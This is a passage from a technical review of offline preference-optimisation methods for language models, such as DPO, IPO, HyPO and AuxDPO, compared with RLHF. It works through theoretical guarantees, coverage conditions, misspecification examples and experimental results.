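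*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) proves a bound on the policy itself. It describes each method by its loss, any constraint on the policy class, and a base policy μ, which replaces π_ref in h. Methods without a reference policy have a uniform μ.

Their benchmark for each method is the policy π⋆ that would minimise its loss on every pair separately, given the true probability p that annotators prefer one response to the other:

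- Under the logistic loss, π⋆ sets h to log(p/(1 − p))/β. With Bradley–Terry annotators and μ = π_ref, this is the RLHF optimum, π_ref · exp(r/β) after normalisation.
- The same loss with a uniform μ makes π⋆ proportional to exp(r/β), so the reference policy no longer affects the target.
- Under IPO's squared loss, π⋆ sets h to (2p − 1)/(2β).

The reference policy π_ref keeps nonsense improbable, and removing it removes that protection. In a small example with β = 1, the target exp(r/β) gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the rare best response becomes the most likely. But if there were also 1,000 nonsensical responses, each with a reward of −2, they would together receive 92% of the probability. The loss itself does not limit this effect, though in practice starting from a fine-tuned model and stopping early do.

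Agarwal and colleagues assume that the policy class contains π⋆. If the trained policy π̂ has an expected loss within ε of the loss of π⋆, the bound is, up to constants,

average KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂) ≤ √(Cε/c) + e^R · Cε/c.

R limits the size of h, and the curvature c measures how steeply the expected loss rises around π⋆. When c is small, very different policies can have nearly the same loss. For example, if B always wins a comparison, raising its predicted probability of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the logistic loss by only 0.009 but multiplies the implied odds by about 10. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the curvature of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as h grows. DPO's trouble with one-sided comparisons therefore appears in the bound as a small c and a large R.

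The guarantee depends on coverage through C. It requires the squared error in the policy's log-probabilities, centred for each prompt, to be at most C times as large on responses from π⋆ as on the data. Setting C to the maximum density ratio always satisfies this condition, and that ratio is 58 for the β = 0.25 target when the data come from π_ref. C can be much smaller if what the model learns about common responses carries over to rare ones. This is a single-policy coverage guarantee because the data need to cover only π⋆ well.

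The bound shrinks slowly as the number of comparisons n grows. Since ε typically falls like 1/√n, even the smaller, square-root term falls only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. A small KL divergence would still be useful, because at a value of 0.02, for example, the average rewards of π̂ and π⋆ differ by at most a tenth of the reward range.

### Which losses have a guarantee

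| Loss | Support for the trained policy's performance |
|---|---|
| DPO | Guarantee relative to the RLHF optimum, if annotators follow Bradley–Terry and the other assumptions hold |
| IPO | Guarantee relative to its own benchmark, if the policy class contains that benchmark at least approximately |
| SLiC-HF | Experiments only |
| KTO | Experiments only |
| SimPO | Experiments only; the bound covers dropping π_ref but not dividing by length |
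| ORPO | Experiments only |

The entry for IPO is only approximately correct. In the three-response example, the squared loss has target values of h proportional to 0.46 for B over A, 0.46 for C over B and 0.76 for C over A. But h adds up along a chain, so the first two targets imply 0.92 for C over A. No policy satisfies all three, so the exact theorem does not apply. Agarwal and colleagues extend the theorem to small violations of its assumption, with a correspondingly larger error.

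The hinge loss fits the theory less well. For every pair on which annotators are neither unanimous nor evenly split, its ideal difference in log-probability is exactly δ, but a policy cannot keep A, B and C all δ apart. The extension to approximate cases also requires a strongly convex loss, which the hinge loss is not. χPO, the modified DPO behind Huang and colleagues' bound, changes the loss to handle gaps in the data.

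### Squared against logistic loss on summaries

To test the analysis, Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts. They paired each loss, logistic and squared, with each of two base policies, π_ref and uniform, and trained the four variants for 20,000 steps each on batches of 32. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and reported results for the logistic loss at 0.1, its best setting, and for the squared loss at 0.5. They prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the summaries with those of the initial policy.

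Both logistic variants improved until about step 2,000 and then collapsed. The squared-loss variants improved at a similar rate and stayed near their peak. The team estimated R as the average gap h in the last batch and calculated the curvature of the loss at that gap.

| Loss | Base policy | Average gap h | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | π_ref | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | Uniform | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
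| Squared (IPO) | π_ref | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | Uniform | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The curvature differs by a factor of about 3,000, and e^R is above 10³¹ for the logistic loss but only about 110 for IPO. These values are too extreme for the bound to guarantee anything about the collapsed DPO policy. The log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries fell in all four variants, mildly under the squared loss and sharply under the logistic loss. The team suspects that this fall caused the collapse.

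Under the squared loss, using π_ref as the base policy gave slightly but consistently better summaries than using a uniform policy. Under the logistic loss, the uniform variant was slightly better at first but fell behind after about 5,000 steps, by which time both variants were producing poor summaries.

The experiment supports the claim that the squared loss is more stable over long training, but it is weaker evidence that IPO gives a better final model. The logistic loss peaked after about 64,000 training examples, roughly one pass through the human comparisons that Zhao and colleagues used for the same task. Stopping there would have avoided the collapse. The test also covered only one small model, and the judge was told to prefer "very short and high quality summaries", so a method that produced longer summaries would have been at a disadvantage.

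## When does DPO end at a worse or better policy than RLHF?

DPO and RLHF return the same policy if their models can express the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. Real systems often break the first condition. InstructGPT's reward model, for instance, was far smaller than its largest policy. A limited reward model can make RLHF optimise the wrong reward, and a limited policy can make DPO learn the wrong behaviour from correct comparisons. With finite data, the results may also differ because a reward may take fewer comparisons to learn than the policy that is optimal for it.

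### Unlimited data, limited models

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* first assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so any difference between DPO and RLHF must come from which rewards and policies the model classes can represent. It scores each policy on the KL-regularised objective with the true reward. There are four cases, depending on whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the optimal policy π⋆.

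A small example adapted from the paper illustrates all of them. A prompt has three possible responses. Left and Right each have a reward of 1, and Middle has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each response probability 1/3, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy splits almost all its probability equally between Left and Right and scores 0.959.

Now suppose the policy network represents Middle as halfway between the other two. The policy then has one adjustable number, u, and gives Left, Middle and Right probabilities proportional to e^u, 1 and e^(−u). It can make either Left or Right more likely than Middle, but not both at once.

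With the true reward, RLHF finds the best policy in this class, which almost always answers Left (or almost always Right) and scores 0.890. DPO does worse because it chooses u to make the implicit reward predict annotators' choices, rather than to increase the policy's reward as RLHF does. Comparisons in which Left beats Middle push u up, and those in which Right beats Middle push it down equally hard. Annotators have no preference between Left and Right, which also favours u = 0. DPO therefore returns the reference policy, which scores 0.667 and answers Middle a third of the time. The paper proves that fresh comparisons during training do not help in a similar example.

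If the same restriction applies to the reward model instead, the result reverses. Middle's reward must now be the average of the other two, and the best fit to the comparisons gives all three the same reward. RLHF therefore returns the reference policy, while DPO, with an unrestricted policy, finds π⋆.

| What the models can express | Method that does at least as well | RLHF score in the example | DPO score in the example |
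|---|---|---|---|
| True reward and π⋆ | Equal | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| True reward only | RLHF | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| π⋆ only | DPO | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Neither, with the same restriction on both | Equal | 0.667 | 0.667 |

When neither class is adequate and the restrictions differ, either method can produce the better policy. The reward that best predicts the comparisons does not always give the better policy. In one of the paper's constructions, the reward class contains a single reward, which gives Left 0.1, Middle 0 and Right −0.1. This reward wrongly ranks Left above Right, and it predicts annotators' choices less well than the constant reward that DPO learns. RLHF still scores 0.729 with it, compared with 0.667 for DPO, because favouring Left happens to reduce the probability of Middle from 0.33 to 0.24.

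In another construction, a more flexible reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, but only by about 0.000005. Such examples rule out a general ranking of the two methods, but they don't show how large the gap is in practice.

The team also tested the cases on GPT-2-large, using a safety dataset and an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF did better when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when only the last block and output layer of the reward model were trained. Both results fit the theory, but the experiment used an online version of DPO, so it tests the claims about ordinary DPO only indirectly.

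The paper also attributes DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments to a weak reward model. A weak reward model cannot fully explain the result on the film-review task, because DPO won there even when PPO trained on the true reward.

### How comparison counts can mislead DPO

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes what DPO does in any restricted policy class. Among the implicit rewards that the class can express, DPO picks the one that minimises

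Σ n(y, y′) · KL(p⋆(y, y′) ‖ p̂(y, y′)),

where n(y, y′) is the number of times annotators compared responses y and y′, p⋆ is the true probability that they prefer y, and p̂ is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards.

If the class can express the true reward, every term can be zero, and how often each pair was compared does not affect the answer. Otherwise some predictions must be wrong, and the comparison counts determine which errors are penalized most. Two teams with the same model, the same annotators and unlimited data can then get different policies because they compared the pairs in different proportions.

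The paper's example uses the same one-number policy as above, with rewards of 1 for Left, 0 for Middle and 2 for Right. The policy should favour Right. But comparisons between Left and Middle carry no information about Right, and they push u towards Left because Left is better than Middle. The policy cannot make Left more likely without making Right less likely, so it favours the wrong response once these comparisons are more than about 3.65 times as common as each of the other two kinds. The results at β = 1 are as follows.

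| Policy | Left | Middle | Right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| DPO, ten times as many Left–Middle pairs | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.42 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO reverses the annotators' preference between Left and Right and ends with a lower average reward than it started with. RLHF cannot lower the average reward if its reward model is accurate and its optimisation is exact. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores at least as well on RLHF's objective must earn at least as much reward.

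The reference policy in this example gives every response a probability of 1/3, so good coverage alone does not prevent DPO from failing. But the failure needs an unusual dataset. If annotators compared pairs sampled from the uniform reference policy, all three kinds of pair would be equally common, and DPO would favour Right. The failure is more likely when the comparisons come from other models, or when a team selects certain kinds of pair on purpose.

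The paper's general analysis assumes that β is large enough to keep the trained policy close to the reference policy. This is a significant limitation, since β is commonly set to 0.1. The reversal in the example does not depend on this assumption, because the implicit reward gaps are exactly proportional to u at any β.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a trainable correction δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. The loss for one comparison becomes

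−log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l) + δ(x, y_w) − δ(x, y_l)).

The corrections are used only during training, to help fit the comparisons. Without a constraint, they could fit all the comparisons by themselves and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore penalises the squared length of the average of δ(x, y)·∇ log π_ref(y|x). When this average is zero, the corrections cover only the parts of the reward that, to a first approximation, would not change RLHF's policy.

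In the example, the constraint forces Left and Right to have the same correction. That correction can account for their shared advantage over Middle, so u only has to account for the difference between them. AuxDPO then gives Right a probability of 0.51 and earns an average reward of 1.20, whatever the balance of the counts, as long as annotators compare all three pairs. This reward is below RLHF's 1.42 because β = 1 is too small for the approximation to be accurate.

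AuxDPO would not help in the earlier example, where Left and Right had equal rewards. The correction would absorb their whole advantage over Middle, and the policy would stay uniform. RLHF improves on the uniform policy in this example only when β is below about a third, where the approximation no longer holds.

AuxDPO outperformed DPO and IPO when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on a general preference dataset and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These comparisons do not include two-stage RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO closes the gap that motivated it. The extra variables might also help for other reasons, such as absorbing noisy labels.

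### How many comparisons does each method need?

Even a model that can express the right answer has to estimate it from limited data. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) derived error rates for RLHF and DPO. They assume that rewards are linear in d_R known features and that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d_P known features, apart from normalisation. They also assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class contains the reference policy, and that the policy features can express everything the reward features can.

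Leaving out logarithms and the coefficients for coverage, the estimation errors after n comparisons are of order

- √(d_R/n) for RLHF
- d_P/(βn) for DPO.

The shortfall is measured in true reward, without the KL penalty, so both methods have a further loss from staying close to the reference policy. This further loss is at most β times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy.

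Suppose both dimensions are 1,000 and β is 0.1. With 10,000 comparisons, the formulas give 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO. They are equal at 100,000 comparisons, and at a million DPO is ahead, with 0.01 compared to 0.03 for RLHF. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better when there are few comparisons relative to the number of features, which they consider usual for language models, and that DPO does better when there are many.

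This crossover is probably not a real difference between the methods, because the different powers of n come from how the bounds measure the worst case. If the reward and the policy use the same features, both methods estimate the same weights from the same data, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* points out that they need equally many comparisons. DPO's rate also may not hold for small datasets, because it applies only when n is above a threshold. That threshold is higher if the comparisons cover some combinations of features poorly.

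As β shrinks, DPO's estimation error grows and its loss from regularisation falls. The best compromise is a β of about √(d_P/n), which gives DPO a total error of order √(d_P/n). In this analysis, RLHF can set β close to zero and keep its error of √(d_R/n). The difference between the two bounds therefore depends on d_P and d_R, the numbers of features that the policy and the reward need. If the policy needs 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO's bound is ten times RLHF's.

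Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that is not linear in the reward features. If the best linear approximation is wrong by up to ε, RLHF's bound gains a 2ε term that more data cannot remove. DPO can shrink the corresponding term by lowering β as n grows, if its policy class still contains the optimal policy. This is the finite-data version of the case in which only the policy class is adequate.

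### When only a few features determine the reward

A policy may need more features than a reward because it has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists. A reward model sees the finished text. For a policy, the value of a token depends on what is likely to follow it. Under the optimal policy, the probability of the next token is proportional to its probability under π_ref multiplied by exp(q⋆/β), where

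q⋆ = β log E[exp(r/β)],

and the average is over completions that π_ref would write after that token. Even if the reward is simple, q⋆ mixes it with the habits of the reference policy.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives an example in which this mixing puts DPO at a disadvantage. Each response has two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, but the value of what follows it depends on all d. A reward model can therefore be fitted by finding a few non-zero weights, while DPO has to estimate all d weights.

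The paper measures the average squared error in the reward gaps between the recorded pairs. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. A reward model that may use only k of the features has an error of about (k log d)/n. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 92, so the reward model needs roughly 1/110 as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

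The proof supports standard RLHF less than this ratio suggests. DPO's lower bound applies only when the number of comparisons, n, is at least of order d² log d. In the example, that is about 900 million comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's rankings contained at most about 1.2 million. With a billion comparisons, both squared errors are small, about 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 10⁻⁷ for the reward model.

Average errors this small can still affect the policy. With a billion comparisons, the theorem implies that DPO's suboptimality is at least about 0.1 and RLHF's is at most about 0.03. But DPO's lower bound falls faster than RLHF's upper bound as the number of comparisons grows, and the two bounds meet at around 11 billion. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer proves that RLHF gives the better policy.

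RLHF's advantage also depends on how the reward is fitted. A brute-force search for the best 10 features out of 10,000 would have to check about 3 × 10³³ sets. A practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, but the error bound proven for it is √((k log d)/n). For every n at which DPO's lower bound applies, this is larger than the d/n that DPO achieves. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage only for the impractical brute-force method. Ordinary reward training, which does nothing to keep the number of features small, also has an error of order d/n.

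Real rewards may also be less sparse than the one in the example. The paper cites an experiment in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If d is 10,000, that puts k between 420 and 750, and the advantage falls from 110 times to between 1.4 and 2.6 times.

The construction shows how DPO can turn a simple target into a complicated one. A small experiment is consistent with this. When GPT-2-large was trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

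### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

An argument from information theory seems to rule out any benefit from a reward model. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, and by the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a dataset can add information about what produced it. Scoring new responses with the reward model adds no human judgements either. Training a reward model first can therefore only lose information, as it does when the reward class cannot express the true reward.

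Swamy and colleagues accept this argument but say it concerns how much information the data contain, not how easily a learner can use it. They propose that RLHF helps on tasks with a generation–verification gap, where judging a response is simpler than producing a good one.

In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to choose the right turn at every junction, and training it may require examples from all of them. Learning to judge routes and then searching for one that passes could take far fewer comparisons than learning every turn directly.

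In this account, RLHF first finds a simple reward that fits the data, then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches the whole policy class. Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a policy by maximizing likelihood directly within that smaller set gives the same result as RLHF, if the model classes contain the relevant solutions. Nobody knows a convenient way to restrict the search to that set without first learning a reward.

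The explanation by Swamy and colleagues also assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. It needs this assumption because reward models and policies often share an architecture, so neither is limited to a smaller set of functions. There is evidence for this tendency, but no general theorem establishes it for language models.

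To test the idea, they trained open language models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. They compared ordinary DPO with an online version that applied the same loss to new responses ranked by a learned reward model. Both versions used the same human comparisons, starting model and hyperparameters. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of training data.

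| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Give both versions the same number | The lead remained |
| Online training stays closer to the reference policy | Use the same regularisation in both | The lead remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts for online training | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only responses from the fine-tuned model, with GPT-4o's labels | Online training still improved a DPO policy |
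| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | Test them on familiar kinds of response | Explicit rewards were more accurate there too |

These tests weaken the alternatives but don't rule them out. With the narrower dataset, online training from the fine-tuned model only roughly matched ordinary DPO, and the improvement appeared when online training started from a model already trained with DPO. The same regularisation formula may not work equally well on old and new responses. Song and colleagues attribute part of the gap to poor coverage, and Swamy and colleagues agree.

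Other experiments tested more directly whether online training helps because judging summaries is easier than generating them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively easy. If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as generating.

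Swamy and colleagues created this situation in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, which take little planning to generate, and online training improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. They then returned to longer summaries but replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written one. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the human one, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training gave no improvement, although another pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

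Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations could produce them. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the comparisons cover them better. The coverage explanation therefore also predicts a smaller benefit. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help. The steady lead across dataset sizes is also hard to interpret. The explanation predicts that the lead will vanish with unlimited data, but Swamy and colleagues suggest that their largest dataset was still far too small to show this.

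Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles is evidence that the difficulty of generation does not by itself explain why implicit rewards are often less accurate than explicit ones. Checking such a cycle is much easier than finding one, yet DPO's implicit reward was no less accurate there than an explicit one. That difficulty may still explain why RLHF ends with a better policy, because RLHF's second stage searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. The search can succeed only if the policy sometimes produces such responses.

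## What can offline training guarantee when the initial policy rarely produces good responses?

In offline training the comparisons are fixed in advance, so a response that the sampling policy rarely produces is also rare in the data. In the three-response example, π_ref gives C a probability of 0.01, so only about 2% of pairs contain it, and the probability that none of a hundred pairs contains it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

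If no comparison involves C, the DPO loss puts no limit on C's probability, which depends instead on how the policy is built and trained. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score and the data imply the correct reward gap between A and B. Gradient descent at β = 0.25 ends with probabilities of about 0.03 for A, 0.97 for B and 0.003 for C, whereas the optimal policy gives C 0.577. In a neural network the scores are linked, so training on A and B can raise or lower C's probability.

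### A guarantee when the data cover every policy

Song and colleagues proved that DPO comes close to the optimum if π_ref covers every policy in the class. Let ε be the average squared error of DPO's implicit reward on responses from π_ref, and let C_glo be the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts, responses and policies. Then

J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≤ C_glo · √(2ε).

The proof has four steps:

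1. DPO's policy π̂ is optimal for its own implicit reward r̂, so π⋆ cannot beat it on the objective that uses r̂. The KL terms cancel, and the suboptimality is at most the average of Δ(y₁) − Δ(y₂), where Δ = r − r̂ is the reward error, y₁ comes from π⋆ and y₂ comes from π̂.
2. An average is never larger than the square root of the average square, so the suboptimality is at most the square root of the average of (Δ(y₁) − Δ(y₂))².
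3. The assumption limits the error only on responses from π_ref, so the proof replaces both y₁ and y₂ with responses from π_ref. Each replacement costs a factor of up to C_glo inside the square root.
4. For two independent responses from π_ref, the average squared difference in error is at most 2ε.

The proof uses coverage only to transfer the error from π_ref to π⋆ and π̂. If either policy favours responses that are rare under π_ref, a small average error on the data can become a large one under that policy.

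The bound is loose even in a small example. If the fitted reward for C is too low by 0.6 at β = 0.25, then ε is 0.0036, C_glo is 100 and the bound is 8.5, while the actual suboptimality is 0.12. Replacing y₁ and y₂ separately improves the bound to 2√(C_glo·ε), or 1.2, which is still ten times the actual value.

The bound also understates how fast learning improves the policy. Cutting the error in C's reward from 0.6 to 0.06 cuts the suboptimality from 0.12 to about 0.002, because suboptimality grows with the square of the reward error near the optimum. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a similar fast rate for offline data. Under its coverage condition, halving the suboptimality takes about twice as many comparisons rather than four times as many.

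Song and colleagues relate ε to the number of comparisons n using a lemma from *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). For bounded rewards, the squared error in reward gaps is proportional to κ²/n, where κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible gaps. κ is about 9.5 if gaps can reach 2 and about 150 if they can reach 5, so rewards are much harder to estimate when preferences are nearly certain.

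For a language model, C_glo is the bigger problem. It is finite because a softmax gives every response some probability, but it can be very large. Responses in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiments could be up to 53 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at least one response of that length has a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁹ or less. If the policy class contains the policy that always gives this response, C_glo is at least 10²⁴⁹. The theorem is informative only if the class is much smaller, or if coverage is measured in a way that accounts for generalisation between responses.

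The theorem is compatible with the Left–Middle–Right example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, where DPO fails although C_glo is only 3. Song and colleagues assume that ε is small, which may be impossible if the policy class cannot express the true reward.

### How an uncovered response can gain probability

Song and colleagues also showed that DPO can fail completely without this coverage, using a counterexample with three responses, A, B and C. Suppose π_ref assigns probability 0.6 to A, 0.4 to B and zero to C. At β = 0.25, π⋆ assigns 0.03 to A and 0.97 to B.

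Another policy has implicit rewards for A and B that are both too low by 0.1. Its average squared error is only 0.01. But lowering an implicit reward by 0.1 multiplies the response's probability by e^(−0.1/0.25), or 0.67, so A and B together have a probability of only 0.67. The other 0.33 goes to C. Since π_ref never produces C, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. In general, if both implicit rewards are too low by √ε, C receives probability 1 − e^(−√ε/β), so the same error gives C more probability when β is smaller.

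The data cannot rule this policy out, because its implicit reward gap between A and B is exactly right and it therefore predicts the recorded choices as well as π⋆ does. Unlike earlier counterexamples, this one does not rely on deterministic preferences or arbitrarily large reward errors.

A policy that exactly minimises IPO's expected loss can also have an infinite KL divergence, because the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of A and B.

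The value is infinite only if C has a probability of exactly zero under π_ref, which does not happen in a softmax language model. If C has a probability of one in a million under π_ref and a reward of 0, the same policy has a suboptimality of about 1.2, which is still larger than the reward gap between A and B.

These examples prove that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that training will produce one. In the example above, gradient descent with separate scores left C at 0.003. The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on accuracy on the data, but it doesn't show what a typical DPO run will do.

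### Why RLHF has a weaker requirement

For standard RLHF, Song and colleagues need π_ref to cover only the policies within a certain KL divergence of it. They assume that the explicit reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′. The policy that is optimal for these scores then satisfies

KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

The divergence equals the average of r̂/β under π̂, minus log Z. The average is at most R′/β and log Z is at least −R′/β, so the divergence is at most 2R′/β. The rest of the proof is the same as for DPO, with C_glo replaced by C_KL, the largest density ratio among policies whose divergence is within this bound. RLHF's suboptimality is then of order C_KL·√ε.

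Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if its reward for C could grow without limit. They consider unbounded rewards unrealistic because engineers routinely clip or normalise reward scores.

The weaker requirement does not always help. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.25, the permitted divergence is 8, but no policy in the three-response example diverges from π_ref by more than log 100, or about 4.6. The condition therefore excludes no policies, and C_KL is still 100. At β = 1, the permitted divergence is 2, and C_KL falls only to about 58.

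The reduction can be negligible for long responses. At β = 0.1, the permitted KL divergence is 20. A policy can stay within that limit while giving 3% probability to a response that π_ref produces with probability 10⁻²⁴⁹, a density ratio of 3 × 10²⁴⁷. Song and colleagues note that a limit on KL still allows exponentially large ratios.

However, bounded scores protect RLHF more strongly than the KL limit does. If the optimisation is exact, the probability of any response can grow by a factor of at most e^(2R′/β), however rare the response is. This factor is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1. The second value is too large for a useful guarantee, but far below 10²⁴⁷.

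The theoretical separation between RLHF and DPO therefore arises because the explicit reward is bounded and the implicit reward is not. Song and colleagues prove that DPO has the same guarantee as RLHF if the search is restricted to policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R′/β. They justify the unequal treatment by noting that clipping a reward model is standard practice, while a policy's log-ratios have no equally natural limit. This describes practice fairly, but the theorem then compares two procedures with different safeguards, so it does not show that a separate reward model contains better information.

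Neither result gives a guarantee under single-policy coverage. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak to provide one. Such guarantees usually come from pessimistic losses, which discourage responses that the data cover poorly.

### HyPO: limiting the divergence with unlabelled samples

Nobody can check every policy's divergence in advance, so Song and colleagues replace the restriction on divergence with a penalty. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), minimises the DPO loss plus λ·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). DPO's regularisation acts only through the recorded responses, whereas HyPO uses new responses from the current policy to estimate the divergence during training. These responses need no labels, so HyPO avoids the reward model and the critic, though it must generate text.

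They tested HyPO on Reddit summarisation with Pythia models, using GPT-4 as the judge. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and produced better summaries, as the theory predicts. It also drifted less than DPO when training continued for five passes through the data. But Song and colleagues report that HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so controlling divergence from the reference policy explains only part of the gap between DPO and RLHF. They suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better.

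The evidence from general chat is less clear. DPO lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. However, HyPO also had a length penalty in this experiment, which may account for some of the difference. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO.

HyPO cannot supply the missing information about good responses. If the data compare only A with B, HyPO with a very small λ selects the policy closest to π_ref among those that fit the comparisons. At β = 0.25, this policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. The penalty prevents C from accidentally receiving most of the probability, but C's probability is still far below the optimal 0.577.

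### A limit for every offline method

No choice of loss can supply information that the comparisons lack. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for any learner whose n comparisons all come from the initial policy. The bound applies to standard RLHF as well as to DPO and HyPO, because generating or scoring more responses adds no human judgements.

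Their construction has one prompt and d possible responses. The initial policy strongly favours one response, making it roughly e^R times as likely as each of the others. The target policy is close to uniform, and the learner has to find out which of many nearly uniform policies it is. Most comparisons are between two copies of the favoured response and reveal nothing. For the hardest target, the average KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂) is at least of order

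min(C/n, 1/d²),

where C is a coverage coefficient that grows like e^R. It compares how much the responses' features vary under the target policy and under a badly matched starting policy. The limit of 1/d² appears because the possible targets are all similar, so even a poor guess is not far from the truth.

Offline learning is still possible when the initial policy rarely produces good responses, but it needs more data. Estimating the policy's weights to within ε takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons, where C grows as the initial policy's coverage of good responses gets worse. Kim and colleagues also prove that collecting new comparisons from the updated policy avoids multiplying C by 1/ε².

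The same effect appears in the three-response example. Estimating the reward gap between C and B with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 36,000 pairs sampled from π_ref. If the sampling policy gave all three responses equal probability, about 1,700 pairs would be enough.

The lower bound is a worst-case result that assumes Bradley–Terry annotators and a policy linear in known features. Learning may be much faster with a different initial policy or a model that generalises well. But any method that does better must use information beyond the comparisons, such as similarities between responses that the model learned in pre-training.

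### When preferred responses lose probability

Generalisation of this kind can also change the probabilities of responses in the data. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both lose probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses even though training has reduced the loss.

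Displacement can occur even at the exact optimum. In the three-response example with β = 0.25, the preferred response's log-probability, averaged over pairs of different responses, is 0.86 lower under π⋆ than under π_ref. This happens mainly because A wins 27% of its comparisons with B, but π⋆ gives A almost no probability.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the log-probability of preferred responses must fall during training. The average change in log-probability over responses from π_ref equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which cannot be positive. If preferred responses have the same distribution as responses from π_ref, they must therefore lose log-probability on average. Song and colleagues reply that the distributions differ, because annotators usually pick the preferred response from two responses generated by π_ref.

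They instead explain displacement as extrapolation, using an example with three responses and two features:

| Response | Features | True reward | Appears in the data? | Initial probability | Optimal probability at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | 5.5 | Yes | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | 10 | No | 0.333 | 0.989 |

(The paper prints the two reward weights in the opposite order, which would make y₁ the best response, but its conclusion requires the order used here.)

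Annotators prefer y₂ to y₁ 99% of the time, and DPO learns from this that the second feature is valuable. Because y₃ has more of that feature than either recorded response, DPO shifts probability from both of them to y₃, a better response that no annotator saw. The density ratio between a policy that favours y₃ and the data is infinite because y₃ is not in the data, but the data cover both features, so the model can still infer y₃'s reward.

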